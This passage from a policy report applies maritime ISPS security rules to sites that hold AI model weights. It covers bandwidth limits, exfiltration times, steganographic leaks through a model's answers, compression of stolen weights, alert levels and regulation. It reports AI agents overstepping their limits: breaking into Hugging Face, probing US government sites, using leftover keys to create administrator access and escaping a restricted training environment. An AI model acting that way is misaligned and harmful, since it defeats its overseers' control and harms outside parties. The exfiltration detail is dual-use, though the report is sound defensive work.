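They would not detect a chip altered in the factory, since the right product would arrive in an intact box with the right documents. Thiergart and colleagues warn that anyone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other defence. The draft's measures therefore start well before delivery. A company would keep an inventory of its suppliers ranked by how critical their products are, assess each supplier continuously, buy from qualified manufacturers, and make suppliers impose the same requirements on their own subcontractors. It would negotiate security features with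 chip makers years ahead, because nobody can add them to a finished chip. IAPS found that AI data centres still depend on some components made in China and recommends that governments identify these and move production to more trusted places.

When the chips arrive, the company would test a sample to check that their security features work, for example that they reject unsigned software. It would also examine critical components with X-rays and electrical tests. Testing a sample is a good way to find a design fault, which every chip of that type shares, but a poor way to find a few altered chips. If an attacker had tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the company tested 1,000 at random, it would have only about a one in ten chance of picking even one altered chip, and the test might still miss the tampering.

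The Code has something similar to these supplier checks. Under B/9.29, a ship that regularly receives the same cargo can arrange with the shipper to have it checked and sealed before it reaches the port. This is a convenience for ships, but an AI site would have to rely on such early checks, because hardly any buyer can take apart an advanced chip and confirm that it matches the design. The dockside checks transfer well, but they would provide only a small part of the protection that an AI site needs.

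### Incoming data

An AI site also receives enormous amounts of data, including training text, software and users' questions to a model, any of which could carry an attack. The closest ship rule may be the one for unaccompanied baggage, which the crew or the port should screen before it goes on board. At ISPS level 1, they may screen any share of it, up to 100%.

Under the SL5 draft, software screens all outside data in a separate holding area, and anything suspicious stays in quarantine until a person decides whether to reject it. If the software flags too much for people to read, they may review a sample large enough to show whether the software is working. The tests are stricter for training data and the site's infrastructure code than for less sensitive material. The company also records which version of the software checked which data, so it can recheck the data when the software improves.

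Keeping records of training data for a second check makes sense because today's screening is unreliable. If a company discovers a new type of attack next year, it can use the records to find out whether it trained a model on poisoned text. This has no obvious equivalent on a ship, whose crew can't usefully search a container again after the port has unloaded it.

The counterpart to the rule against accepting unordered stores is that computers in a weight enclave run only programs on an approved list. A company can list its software this way, but it can't approve billions of web pages one by one. It has to accept training data from strangers and look for the bad parts, which is closer to how a ferry handles passengers.

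### What leaves the building

B/9.15 applies to people who want to board. The crew have much less reason to search people going ashore, because most of what the Code protects is too large to carry off or of little use to a thief. At an AI site, the search on the way out is more important, because smuggling in an empty storage drive does no harm by itself, but the visitor may leave with the model on it.

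Guards can't stop every drive from leaving, however. The SL5 draft limits how much data may leave a weight enclave by cable, and requires staff to move anything larger, such as a copy of the weights for another enclave, on encrypted physical media. Drives holding the most valuable data on the site would therefore sometimes leave with permission. The Code's cargo rules could be reused in reverse, to control drives leaving the site. Guards would check that each drive matched an approved list, that its seal was intact and that the right person was carrying it. Staff at the destination would refuse any drive they were not expecting, and raise an alarm if an expected drive failed to arrive.

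Most theft would probably happen over the network, where a guard would not see it. A company can look for suspicious transfers, but a skilled attacker will try to disguise theft as ordinary traffic. The company can also limit the total amount of data that leaves, whatever it contains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits this use of upload limits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network.

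Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, describes an early version of these limits among more than 100 security controls. The company's systems could block traffic when unusual network use suggested a theft. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had taken over much of its network would find it very hard to copy the weights before someone noticed. Introducing the limits also required the company to find out where its data was going, which helped it detect other problems.

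### How long would a theft take?

The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, about the size of a model with 500 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. The table applies to a thief who has already reached the weights and can use the entire outgoing connection.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
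| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy the model during a night shift. At 1 megabit, the defenders would have three months to notice the theft, and at 100 kilobits the model would probably be out of date before the thief had all of it. These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection. Somebody would notice that because it would block everyone else's traffic, so a real theft would take longer.

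Thiergart and colleagues would build the limit into hardware at the edge of the weight enclave, so that it would hold even if an attacker controlled every computer inside. They do not give a figure, because the limit depends on the model's size and the attacker's strength. The company would also have to run regular tests in which its own staff try to get data out.

A low limit makes research harder, and the draft suggests ways to cope. Systems that need a lot of data can go inside the enclave. A model can leave out its intermediate reasoning and send only its answer. It can also send the outline of an experiment to a less capable model outside, which does the detailed work. Training one model across several sites may become impractical, since the sites would normally have to exchange huge updates constantly. As a speculative solution, the draft suggests carrying the updates between sites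 once a day on physical drives.

The ship rules have no similar measure. Slowing a threat down doesn't weaken it on a ship, because a bomb does its damage as soon as it goes off. At an AI site, this measure may be the most valuable control, since it still works after many others have failed. It also gives an approver a number to check, which few parts of a ship security plan do.

### A busy service has to send data

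Limits on outbound data work best when a site has little reason to send anything out. A public AI service has to send answers to its customers. If it produces 1 million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, it sends 4 megabytes a second, or 1 terabyte every 2.9 days. The company can't set the limit below that rate without cutting off customers.

A thief who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the model in answers that looked normal. The thief would need to hide them because customers would see nonsense if pieces of the model replaced all the answers. A model can often continue a sentence with any of several words, and the thief could use the choice of word to encode a few bits. An accomplice with ordinary customer accounts could then collect the answers and decode them.

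*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect stolen data hidden in a model's responses. A model picks each word partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted computer with the same model, question and seed should therefore choose almost exactly the same words. Small differences in how chips round numbers cause occasional mismatches, so the researchers measured how large these differences normally are and flagged words that they were unlikely to explain. A thief who wants to escape detection can hide data only in word choices that rounding could plausibly have caused.

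In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the original, with a false alarm rate below 1%. For a 1-terabyte model, it increased the time needed for a theft from about one day to more than 200 days. If it worked equally well for the service described above, the theft would take about 580 days instead of 2.9. However, the largest commercial models are many times bigger than those tested. A company would also need a second set of computers that the attacker had not taken over.

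*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the model's answers before they cross the boundary, so that a company can set a tighter limit on outgoing data. This would help because text generally compresses much better than weights. If a company could compress answers to a tenth of their size, the service would need only 3.2 megabits per second, and stealing the weights would take at least 29 days. In the paper's more ambitious design, a weaker model outside the boundary writes the full replies to customers, and the strongest model only answers that model's short questions.

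The SL5 draft avoids the problem by not allowing the protected network any connection to the outside world. Its bandwidth limit therefore suits a company that uses its best model internally, and the draft calls for other controls if the outputs are not much smaller than the weights. A company that sells access to the same model must either accept weaker protection or find another way to serve it. The limit would work poorly as a uniform rule, so two AI sites may need different plans.

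A service can also leak information about its model through correct answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites research in which an attacker learned a model's approximate weights or details of its architecture by sending it ordinary queries. The paper suggests a narrow, closely monitored interface and limits on how much each customer can ask. Comparing the model's answers with a trusted copy's would not help, because the answers are correct.

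### What if the thief compresses the weights?

A thief could send a compressed copy of the model, which would be smaller than the full file assumed in the arithmetic so far. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, usually to a half or a quarter of their original size. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to work well straight away. A thief could compress the model further, accept a damaged copy, and repair it later with a little more training.

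In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's weights could be compressed. They split the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns, and then repeated the process on the remaining errors. To repair the model, they trained it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. They estimated that thieves could make a model 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss.

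| Limit on outgoing data | Full size | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 32 megabits per second (the busy service) | 2.9 days | 4.3 hours | 42 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 58 days | 9 days |

A faster theft gives defenders much less time to catch the thief. In the model that Brown and colleagues use, a thief has the same probability *p* of being caught each day and succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T* if the theft takes *T* days. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a thief succeeds 39% of the time if the theft takes 93 days and 94% of the time if it takes 5.8 days.

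The evidence for the highest compression is weaker than the table suggests. The best result came from a small 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose score on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model, which the researchers repaired with much less training, scored 48.5% on the same test, against about 70% for the original. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and inferred that 160-fold compression might be possible, but they did not show that the compressed model would still perform well. However, larger models seemed easier to compress, and frontier models are larger than any of these.

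A cautious company would therefore assume that thieves can compress its weights well. If it wants a theft to take at least 2.5 years even after hundredfold compression, it must lower the limit from 100 kilobits per second to 1, which is about 20 words of plain text a second. A research team might manage with that, but a public service could not. Sixteenfold compression would cut the time needed to steal the busy service's weights from 580 days to 36, and hundredfold compression would cut it to 6, even with the checks that Rinberg and colleagues propose.

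Brown and colleagues also tried to make theft harder. A company could train its weights so that they compress badly, or keep altering the stored copy so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. They found a hidden watermark in the weights most promising, because it requires few resources and survives reasonably well when a thief modifies the model. The company could use the watermark to prove where a stolen model came from, but not to prevent the theft.

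## Who carries out the plan, and what happens when the threat rises?

A ship security plan names one security officer on board and another ashore, but the master has final authority. When a government raises the ISPS security level, the crew switch to stricter measures that the plan already describes. A site that holds AI model weights could copy much of this, although it has no equivalent of the master and several firms may share the building.

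### The two security officers

Under A/12, the ship security officer inspects the ship regularly, supervises the plan and proposes changes to it. The officer also checks that the crew have had enough training, keeps the security equipment working and reports every security incident. When cargo or stores arrive, the officer coordinates their security with the port.

The company security officer may cover several ships if the company states clearly which ones. A/11 lists thirteen duties for this officer, including looking after the assessment and the plan, telling each ship what threats it is likely to meet, arranging internal audits, and making sure the company promptly corrects any faults. The auditors must be independent of the work they audit unless the company or ship is too small for that (A/9.4.1), an exception that could hardly apply to a frontier AI developer.

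At an AI developer, the equivalent of the company security officer would cover every site, because someone has to know where all the copies of the weights are. Some copies may be in places that people don't think of as sites. *Security*, a talk by one of the people behind the SL5 draft standard, mentions that weights are sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware as well as in data centres.

Each site would also need its own security officer. A ship's security officer lives on board, but a data centre's security manager goes home at night, so every shift would need a deputy with the same powers.

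At an AI site, the job also requires broader knowledge than it does at sea. IMO lists twenty subjects in which both officers should have some training, such as how to search people and how attackers get around security measures, but none is about computer networks. The US Coast Guard's newer rules add a separate cybersecurity officer, and an AI site could do the same. Someone would then have to settle any disagreement between the security officer and the cybersecurity officer, for example over whether to let an unvetted technician in to repair a failing firewall.

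### The master, and who could stop a training run

Under SOLAS regulation XI-2/8, no one, including the company and the charterer, may prevent a decision that the master considers necessary for the ship's safety and security. The master may refuse to load cargo or to let anyone aboard except authorized government officials. The rule protects the master from objections by the charterer, the customer who hires the ship and could lose a lot of money if it sails late.

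If safety and security conflict, the ship's master must put safety first. The master may then take temporary security measures and must inform the flag state at once. A fire alarm at an AI site would create the same conflict, because staff must be able to leave the machine hall immediately, even if a thief set off the alarm. As a temporary measure, guards might check people for storage drives at the assembly point.

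An AI site has no obvious equivalent of a ship's master. The building manager controls the doors and the power but may not know what the computers are doing. The head of the training run knows but has a strong reason to keep it going. The security officer understands the threat but may lack the authority to interrupt expensive work. These people may also have different employers, if the developer rents machines from a cloud provider that rents the building from a landlord.

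Ships often have a similar mix of firms. One may own the ship, while others manage it, recruit the crew and charter it. SOLAS gives the security duties to whichever firm has taken responsibility for operating the ship. Under regulation XI-2/5, the master must also have information on board that shows who appoints the crew and who decides how the ship is used.

At an AI site, the developer seems best suited to the role of operating company because it decides where to put the weights and who can use them. The site plan could record who employs the guards, technicians and network engineers, and who decides what runs on the machines.

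So far, developers have stopped training through company-wide decisions. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, the pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

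In late September OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites during the summer. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

A developer can stop training for weeks if it wants to, but a ship's master's authority is most useful when there is no time to consult head office. At an AI site, the duty officer should be able to cut outgoing connections, suspend anyone's access and pause a training run without asking permission. Cutting connections is the most important step against an outside thief, who could still copy a paused model. Pausing the run helps more if the model is misbehaving or someone may be altering it. Restarting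 is seldom urgent, so it could require approval from someone more senior.

A false alarm that briefly stops a training run mostly wastes computing time, because training software saves its progress at intervals. If a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, stopping for an hour costs about $200,000, which is small compared with the cost of losing the model. The developer would have to promise not to punish an officer who stopped a run in good faith, or nobody would dare to do it.

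### How governments set the ISPS level

ISPS level 1 is the normal level, and the crew maintain its minimum measures at all times. Level 2 adds measures for a period of heightened risk. Level 3 applies for a limited time when an incident is probable or imminent, even if nobody knows the exact target.

The flag state sets the level for its ships, and the port state sets it for its ports and the ships in them. If the two differ, the ship must follow the higher one. Under A/4.1, governments should consider four factors:

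- how credible the information about the threat is;
- how well other information corroborates it;
- how specific or imminent the threat is;
- how serious the consequences of an incident could be.

A government can go straight from level 1 to level 3. Ships must respond to a higher level without undue delay, acknowledge the change and report any difficulty in carrying it out. The level itself need not be particularly sensitive, although the information behind it may be (B/4.13). A government can therefore warn a whole fleet without revealing its sources.

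The war with Iran in 2026 showed how quickly security levels can rise. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and Denmark raised its ships in and around the Persian Gulf to level 2 the same day. By 5 March it had raised them to level 3, citing the escalating conflict and the risk of collateral damage (Danish Maritime Authority's *Security level raised in the Persian Gulf* (2026)). *Technical Circular No. 008* (2026) from IRClass, an Indian classification society, collects notices from many other flag states, including one dated 3 March that ordered an immediate increase.

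The four factors evidently leave plenty of room for judgment, because governments set different levels for the Persian Gulf region. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *MARSEC/ISPS-level 3 in the Persian Gulf* announced level 3 for an area that included the Arabian Sea. The Bahamas required only level 2 in the Persian Gulf from 17 March and left its ships everywhere else at level 1 (Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Strait of Hormuz, Persian Gulf, Gulf of Oman and Arabian Sea* (2026)). Denmark kept ports in the area, other than Iran's, at level 1, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *The Persian Gulf, Strait of Hormuz*.

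Raising the security level also helps only if the measures it triggers suit the threat. By mid-November, IMO had verified more than 130 attacks on commercial ships since February, in which at least 25 seafarers died (ITLN's *IMO calls on States to enforce maritime rules in Hormuz* (2026)).

### What changes at each level

The table's middle column summarizes IMO's guidance on access to a ship. The last column is an inference about what an AI site could do.

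| ISPS level | Access to a ship (B/9.14 to B/9.17) | Possible equivalent at an AI site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check identities and reasons for boarding; search some people; lock unattended spaces | The site's normal rules for entry, access to the weights and outgoing data |
| 2 | Close some access points; search people more often and more thoroughly; add deck patrols; escort visitors | Escort all contractors; postpone visits and non-urgent repairs; let fewer people reach the weights; lower the limit on outgoing data |
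| 3 | Use a single access point; admit only those responding to the incident; stop cargo work; evacuate or move the ship if necessary | Admit only responders and essential staff; suspend deliveries and all transfers of weights; cut outside connections; pause training if necessary |

At level 3 the crew must also follow instructions from whoever is responding to the threat. The plan lists measures the crew could take, but nobody can predict exactly what a government will ask for. The master may still ask for an instruction to be clarified or changed if it might endanger the ship. An AI site would need someone entitled to do the same. For example, an official might order staff to cut the building's power without realizing that this could also disable the cameras and electronic locks.

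A site could make most of the changes in the last column within hours if it had prepared for them. A company that has no list of who is essential, for example, could spend days arguing over whose access to the weights to restrict.

Lowering the data limit would help even during a theft. A thief sending a 1-terabyte model at 1 megabit per second needs about 93 days. If an alert on day 62 led the site to cut the limit to 100 kilobits per second, sending the remaining third of the model would take about 309 days instead of 31. That could give the defenders about nine more months to find the thief.

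### Alert levels are not security levels

A higher alert barely changes a site's SL, the strength of attacker it can withstand. Suppose a government warns a site built to SL3 that a foreign intelligence agency is targeting it. The staff can go to the highest alert that afternoon, but the building will still be SL3, because extra guards can't remove a backdoor from a chip or make the walls block radio signals. An outsider would need to know both the alert level and the SL to judge how well protected the weights are at a given moment.

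AI developers' own policies raise security in response to what a model can do, regardless of how active thieves are at the time. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), developers commit to protecting weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as their models approach certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

Moving to a higher SL takes much longer than raising an alert. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. Thiergart and colleagues therefore concentrate on what companies cannot add at short notice, such as suitable buildings, secure hardware and an organization that can vet its staff. A company would have to start work on these things years before it decided to activate SL5. It would presumably spend the final six months moving people and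 work into the new facilities, disconnecting networks and bringing the strictest procedures into force.

Six months is fast for a construction project but too slow to stop an attack already under way. At 1 megabit per second, a thief could copy a 1-terabyte model almost twice in that time. In 2024 RAND judged that AI companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations in about a year if they made them a priority. One of these recommendations was to write a security plan based on a comprehensive threat model.

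An AI site would therefore benefit from alert levels as well as an SL, but the ISPS version would need some changes. The possible consequences of an incident, one of the four factors in A/4.1, are always serious for frontier weights. If whoever set the level relied heavily on this factor, the site might never return to level 1, and staff would soon treat level 2 as normal. The level should depend mainly on evidence that someone is preparing or carrying out a theft.

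Announcing every change would also be risky. News of an alert may lead a bomber to give up on attacking a port, but it may lead a corrupt employee to destroy evidence or hurry to finish copying the weights. A site could avoid this by making some changes quietly, such as watching certain accounts more closely, and by practising the visible ones so often that staff did not know which alerts were real.

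All sites that hold the same weights should normally go on alert together. A ship may never be at a lower security level than the port it is visiting, because a less secure ship would be a weak point in a port on alert. Similarly, a thief who found one data centre on high alert could try another that had the same model. Who should set the security level for AI sites depends on which authority oversees them.

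### Dividing the work between two firms

A ship and a port each have their own security plan, and each may assume the other is watching the gangway. The two sides settle such questions in writing with a Declaration of Security. IMO's model form lists eleven activities, including controlling access to the ship, monitoring the area around it and handling stores. For each activity, the port's or the ship's security officer initials a column to show which side will do it. The form also records the dates, the ISPS levels of ship and port, and contact details.

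Governments decide when a declaration is necessary. Under A/5.2 a ship can also request one if:

- it is at a higher ISPS level than the port or the other ship;
- governments have agreed to use declarations on that route or for that ship;
- there has been a threat or incident involving the ship or the port;
- the port does not need an approved security plan;
- it is dealing with another ship that does not need one.

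The other side must acknowledge the request, but the Code doesn't say that it must agree.

A developer and a data centre operator could use much the same form. Cloud providers already publish descriptions of which security tasks are theirs and which are the customer's, but these apply to all customers and don't name anyone at a particular building. A declaration for one AI site might look like this, with exactly one firm responsible for each task.

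| Task | Responsible firm |
|---|---|
| Guard the outer doors | Landlord |
| Escort repair technicians in the machine halls | Cloud provider |
| Decide who can reach the weights | Developer |
| Check and record every drive that leaves | Cloud provider |
| Watch for unusual outgoing traffic | Developer |
| Order the outside connections cut | Developer |
| Cut them | Cloud provider |

To write the table, the firms have to discuss awkward cases. The cloud provider has to know whose order to cut the connections it should accept at night, and whether it may cut them without an order if it can't reach anyone. The landlord might resist raising an alert because it would inconvenience any other customers in the building, even though it had nothing to do with them.

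The maritime form records who will carry out each measure but not how well, and this weakness matters more at an AI site. A ship and a port can use the form because each normally has an approved plan that describes the measures in detail. A landlord may have no such plan, so "guard the outer doors" could mean one receptionist. The model form allows for an annex with specific arrangements, and the AI version would need one. The annex could state how many guards will be on duty and how quickly they must respond to an alarm.

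Many Declarations of Security cover a single visit to a port, but a developer may stay in a data centre for years. The developer and the data centre operator would therefore have to renew their agreement at set intervals and after any change of contractor. They should also settle the measures for all three alert levels before the weights arrive, because the developer would have less bargaining power afterwards.

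### Raising the alarm

The flag state chooses who receives a ship's silent alarm, and the recipients may include the shipping company. The flag state must immediately tell the countries near the ship (SOLAS regulation XI-2/6). Governments must also give IMO the names of people who are available at all times to receive these alerts. The alarm is silent because hijackers might harm the crew if they knew someone had called for help.

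An employee at an AI site might need a silent alarm for the same reason, if someone was threatening them or their family. It would also help against a hacker who controls the company's network or a misbehaving model with access to staff messages, since either may be able to see that the security team has noticed something. The alarm should therefore use a separate channel and reach someone outside the affected network.

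Most warnings will be less dramatic. SOLAS defines a security incident as "any suspicious act or circumstance" that threatens a ship's security, so the crew must report failed attempts and odd events as well as successful attacks. This low threshold would suit an AI site. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had signs of trouble well before its models broke into Hugging Face. A duty to report such signs might have brought them to someone who could act, though a site with thousands of automated alerts a day would have to decide which ones to report.

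OpenAI has since tried to speed up its warnings. 刘 reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) that the company's new monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity by a model. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends on the rate limit for outgoing data. At 1 gigabit per second, 225 gigabytes could leave in that time, more than a fifth of a 1-terabyte model. If the thief first compressed the model sixteenfold, all of it could leave in about 8 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, only 225 megabytes could leave in 30 minutes.

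### Responding to a theft

The Code is less useful once an attack has started, because its preamble excludes "the actual response to attacks". A ship's plan still has to include procedures for responding to threats and breaches, keeping critical operations going and evacuating people. But these procedures cover what the crew do until help arrives, and the navy or police decide how to retake a hijacked ship.

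An AI company can't leave the response to someone else in the same way, because no outsider knows its network well enough to act quickly. Its site plan would need to cover at least four things that a ship's plan does not.

**Cutting connections.** Security teams sometimes watch an intruder before acting so that they can find every way in, because an intruder who loses only one may return through another. With model weights, the intruder could copy everything while the team watches, so the plan should state how much data may leave before someone has to cut the connection. A low limit on how fast data can leave gives the team more time to watch.

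The company needs to preserve evidence so that it can find out what the thief took. IMO's security manual covers preserving evidence after an incident on a ship, where investigators may be looking for fingerprints or camera footage. At an AI site, the evidence is mostly in logs and in the computers' memory, and switching a computer off erases its memory. Staff should therefore disconnect a suspect machine from the network before they consider turning it off. The company should also keep copies of the logs where the intruder can't alter them. Even with specialists helping, Fireworks AI took five weeks to discover that its first account of its October breach was wrong.

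Intruders often steal passwords and digital keys so that they can come back, so the company has to replace every key an intruder could have reached, including forgotten ones. Axios describes a case at OpenAI in which one model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator access. New keys can't protect an encrypted copy of the weights that a thief already has, because the old key still opens it, so investigators must also find out whether the thief took that key.

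Other sites that hold the same weights may need a warning because they could be attacked next. Cloud providers, customers and the government may also need to know, especially if the stolen model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI contacted the federal agencies involved in its September disclosure, although it had concluded that its agents had probably not exposed any private information.

A company would also have to arrange outside help in advance. After the Hugging Face breach, a safety and security committee oversaw OpenAI's review. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what had happened, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). A site plan could list such contacts with 24-hour telephone numbers, as a ship's plan does for the company security officer. Outsiders entering a Red Zone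 would still require an escort, so the plan should specify who would provide one during a crisis.

### Drills and exercises

Part A requires drills and exercises at "appropriate intervals". Part B suggests holding drills at least every three months and exercises at least once each calendar year, with no more than 18 months between exercises. Drills should test individual parts of the plan, such as the response to a stowaway or a bomb threat. Exercises are larger and should test communications, coordination, resources and response. They may involve the company security officer, the port and government authorities, and can be live rehearsals or discussions around a table.

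Under B/13.6, a ship should hold another drill within a week if more than a quarter of its crew is replaced at once by people who have not taken part in a drill on that ship in the last three months. This would be a good rule for an AI site, particularly when the landlord hires a new guard company. The one-quarter threshold should apply to each team separately, because a completely new team of guards might be only a small share of everyone who works at the site.

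The quarterly drills at an AI site could each take one element of the response:

- The duty officer cuts the outgoing connections, and someone measures how long it takes.
- A tester tries to leave with a storage drive.
- The night shift receives an order to go to the highest alert level.
- Engineers replace the keys to a test copy of a model and check that nothing still accepts the old ones.

The yearly exercise could simulate a theft that involves the developer, the cloud provider and the landlord, since the gaps between them are hard to find in a drill at one firm. Involving government has some precedent. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour discussion in which the American cybersecurity agency and private companies worked through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system and looked for ways to share information and work together.

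Discussions like this cost little and can show that two people each expected the other to make a call, but they can't show whether a switch works. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a kill switch failed when one of OpenAI's models escaped a restricted training environment in September 2026. A site should therefore occasionally stop a real training run to test the switch. At the $200,000 an hour assumed earlier, four one-hour tests a year would cost $800,000, though the company could reduce this by testing during planned maintenance.

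## Who could approve and inspect an AI site's plan?

Neither the European Union's code of practice on AI nor the three American state laws on frontier AI require anyone outside a company to approve a security plan for a particular AI site. All four call for large developers to describe how they protect their weights, and Illinois will require an outside audit starting in 2028. But they apply to each developer as a whole, so an official could learn a lot about a company's policies without knowing which buildings hold its models.

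### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act obliges companies to manage the most serious risks from their most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they are doing this by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A company that signs it must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers, including insiders, its defences should stop. It must keep a register of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. It must restrict access to data centres and regularly inspect them for unauthorized people and devices. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. Models are exempt if anybody can already download a more capable one.

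The company reports on these measures model by model, although some of them apply inside individual buildings. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must give the EU's AI Office a report that covers the Security Goal, the measures taken and how well they match guidance such as RAND's. The office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The company does not have to wait for the office's approval before launching the model, and a regular outside security review is expected only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

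The American state laws require much less detail. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how they secure unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum measures, and a developer may redact anything whose publication would endanger its cybersecurity. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million and to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so an equally capable model trained with less computing would fall outside it.

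The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording on weights and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive developers' reports. The office may also make rules, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could ask for more information later. An earlier version of the act would have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers changed this to align the law with California's.

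Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. The governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, but it takes effect in stages (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and the framework and annual audit become compulsory a year later.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may keep them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

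| Rules | What they apply to | Requirement on weights | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Companies that sign, model by model | A Security Goal and a list of measures, some of them physical | AI Office receives a report; outside reviews if in-house expertise is inadequate |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | A published description of how they secure unreleased weights | State emergency office receives risk summaries and incident reports |
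| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | The same | New state office receives reports; attorney general can seek penalties |
| Illinois Act | Large developers | The same, from 2028 | Annual independent audit from 2028; attorney general can seek penalties |

An auditor in Illinois will check whether the developer has a framework covering the required subjects and follows it, but not whether the framework is strong enough to protect the weights. A developer that promised very little could therefore pass easily. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, including failing to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for a frontier developer, but they still give its lawyers a reason to make the promises vague.

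The disclosure statements required in New York and Illinois list a developer's offices in the state but not the data centres that hold its weights. The reporting rules in all three state laws treat the theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovered a theft might therefore have no duty to report it under these provisions until somebody was hurt. A ship's crew, by contrast, must report suspicious events even if no harm results.

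### Voluntary standards and company promises

The American government is also working on standards for data centres. In the summer of 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many of the country's technical standards, published SP 800-239, a draft on security in AI data centres. It covers access to the computing systems, their management, the computation itself and data storage. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) explains that the draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff to a related initiative. A ship security plan has most to offer on the subjects left to that initiative.

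NIST's draft divides responsibility between the data centre operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, but concentrates on the operator. The state laws apply to the developer. If the developer and the operator are different firms, the developer could comply with the law while the operator followed a voluntary standard that did not cover doors or guards. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein notes that other NIST publications have become compulsory for government contractors.

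The SL5 draft standard covers both buildings and networks in much more detail, but it relies on self-certification by the company's head of security or the site manager. Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this provides. The person signing might have designed the defences, and would probably know how refusing to sign would hurt the company.

Developers' policies differ in how specific they are. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes regular checks by third-party auditors among its security controls. Anthropic designed the controls it introduced in May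 2025 mainly to stop criminals and other attackers without a state's resources.

These policies apply to models or to the company, and none requires an outsider to approve a plan for each site. The company can also rewrite its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It may have had good reasons, but a company with an approved plan would need someone else's agreement before weakening the plan's measures.

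### Four possible approvers

A government agency, private reviewers, an industry body or the company itself could approve a site plan. Mitch and colleagues used case studies and interviews to rate similar options for whole companies. Their ratings are expert judgments about systems that do not exist yet.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government enforces standards | High | High | High |
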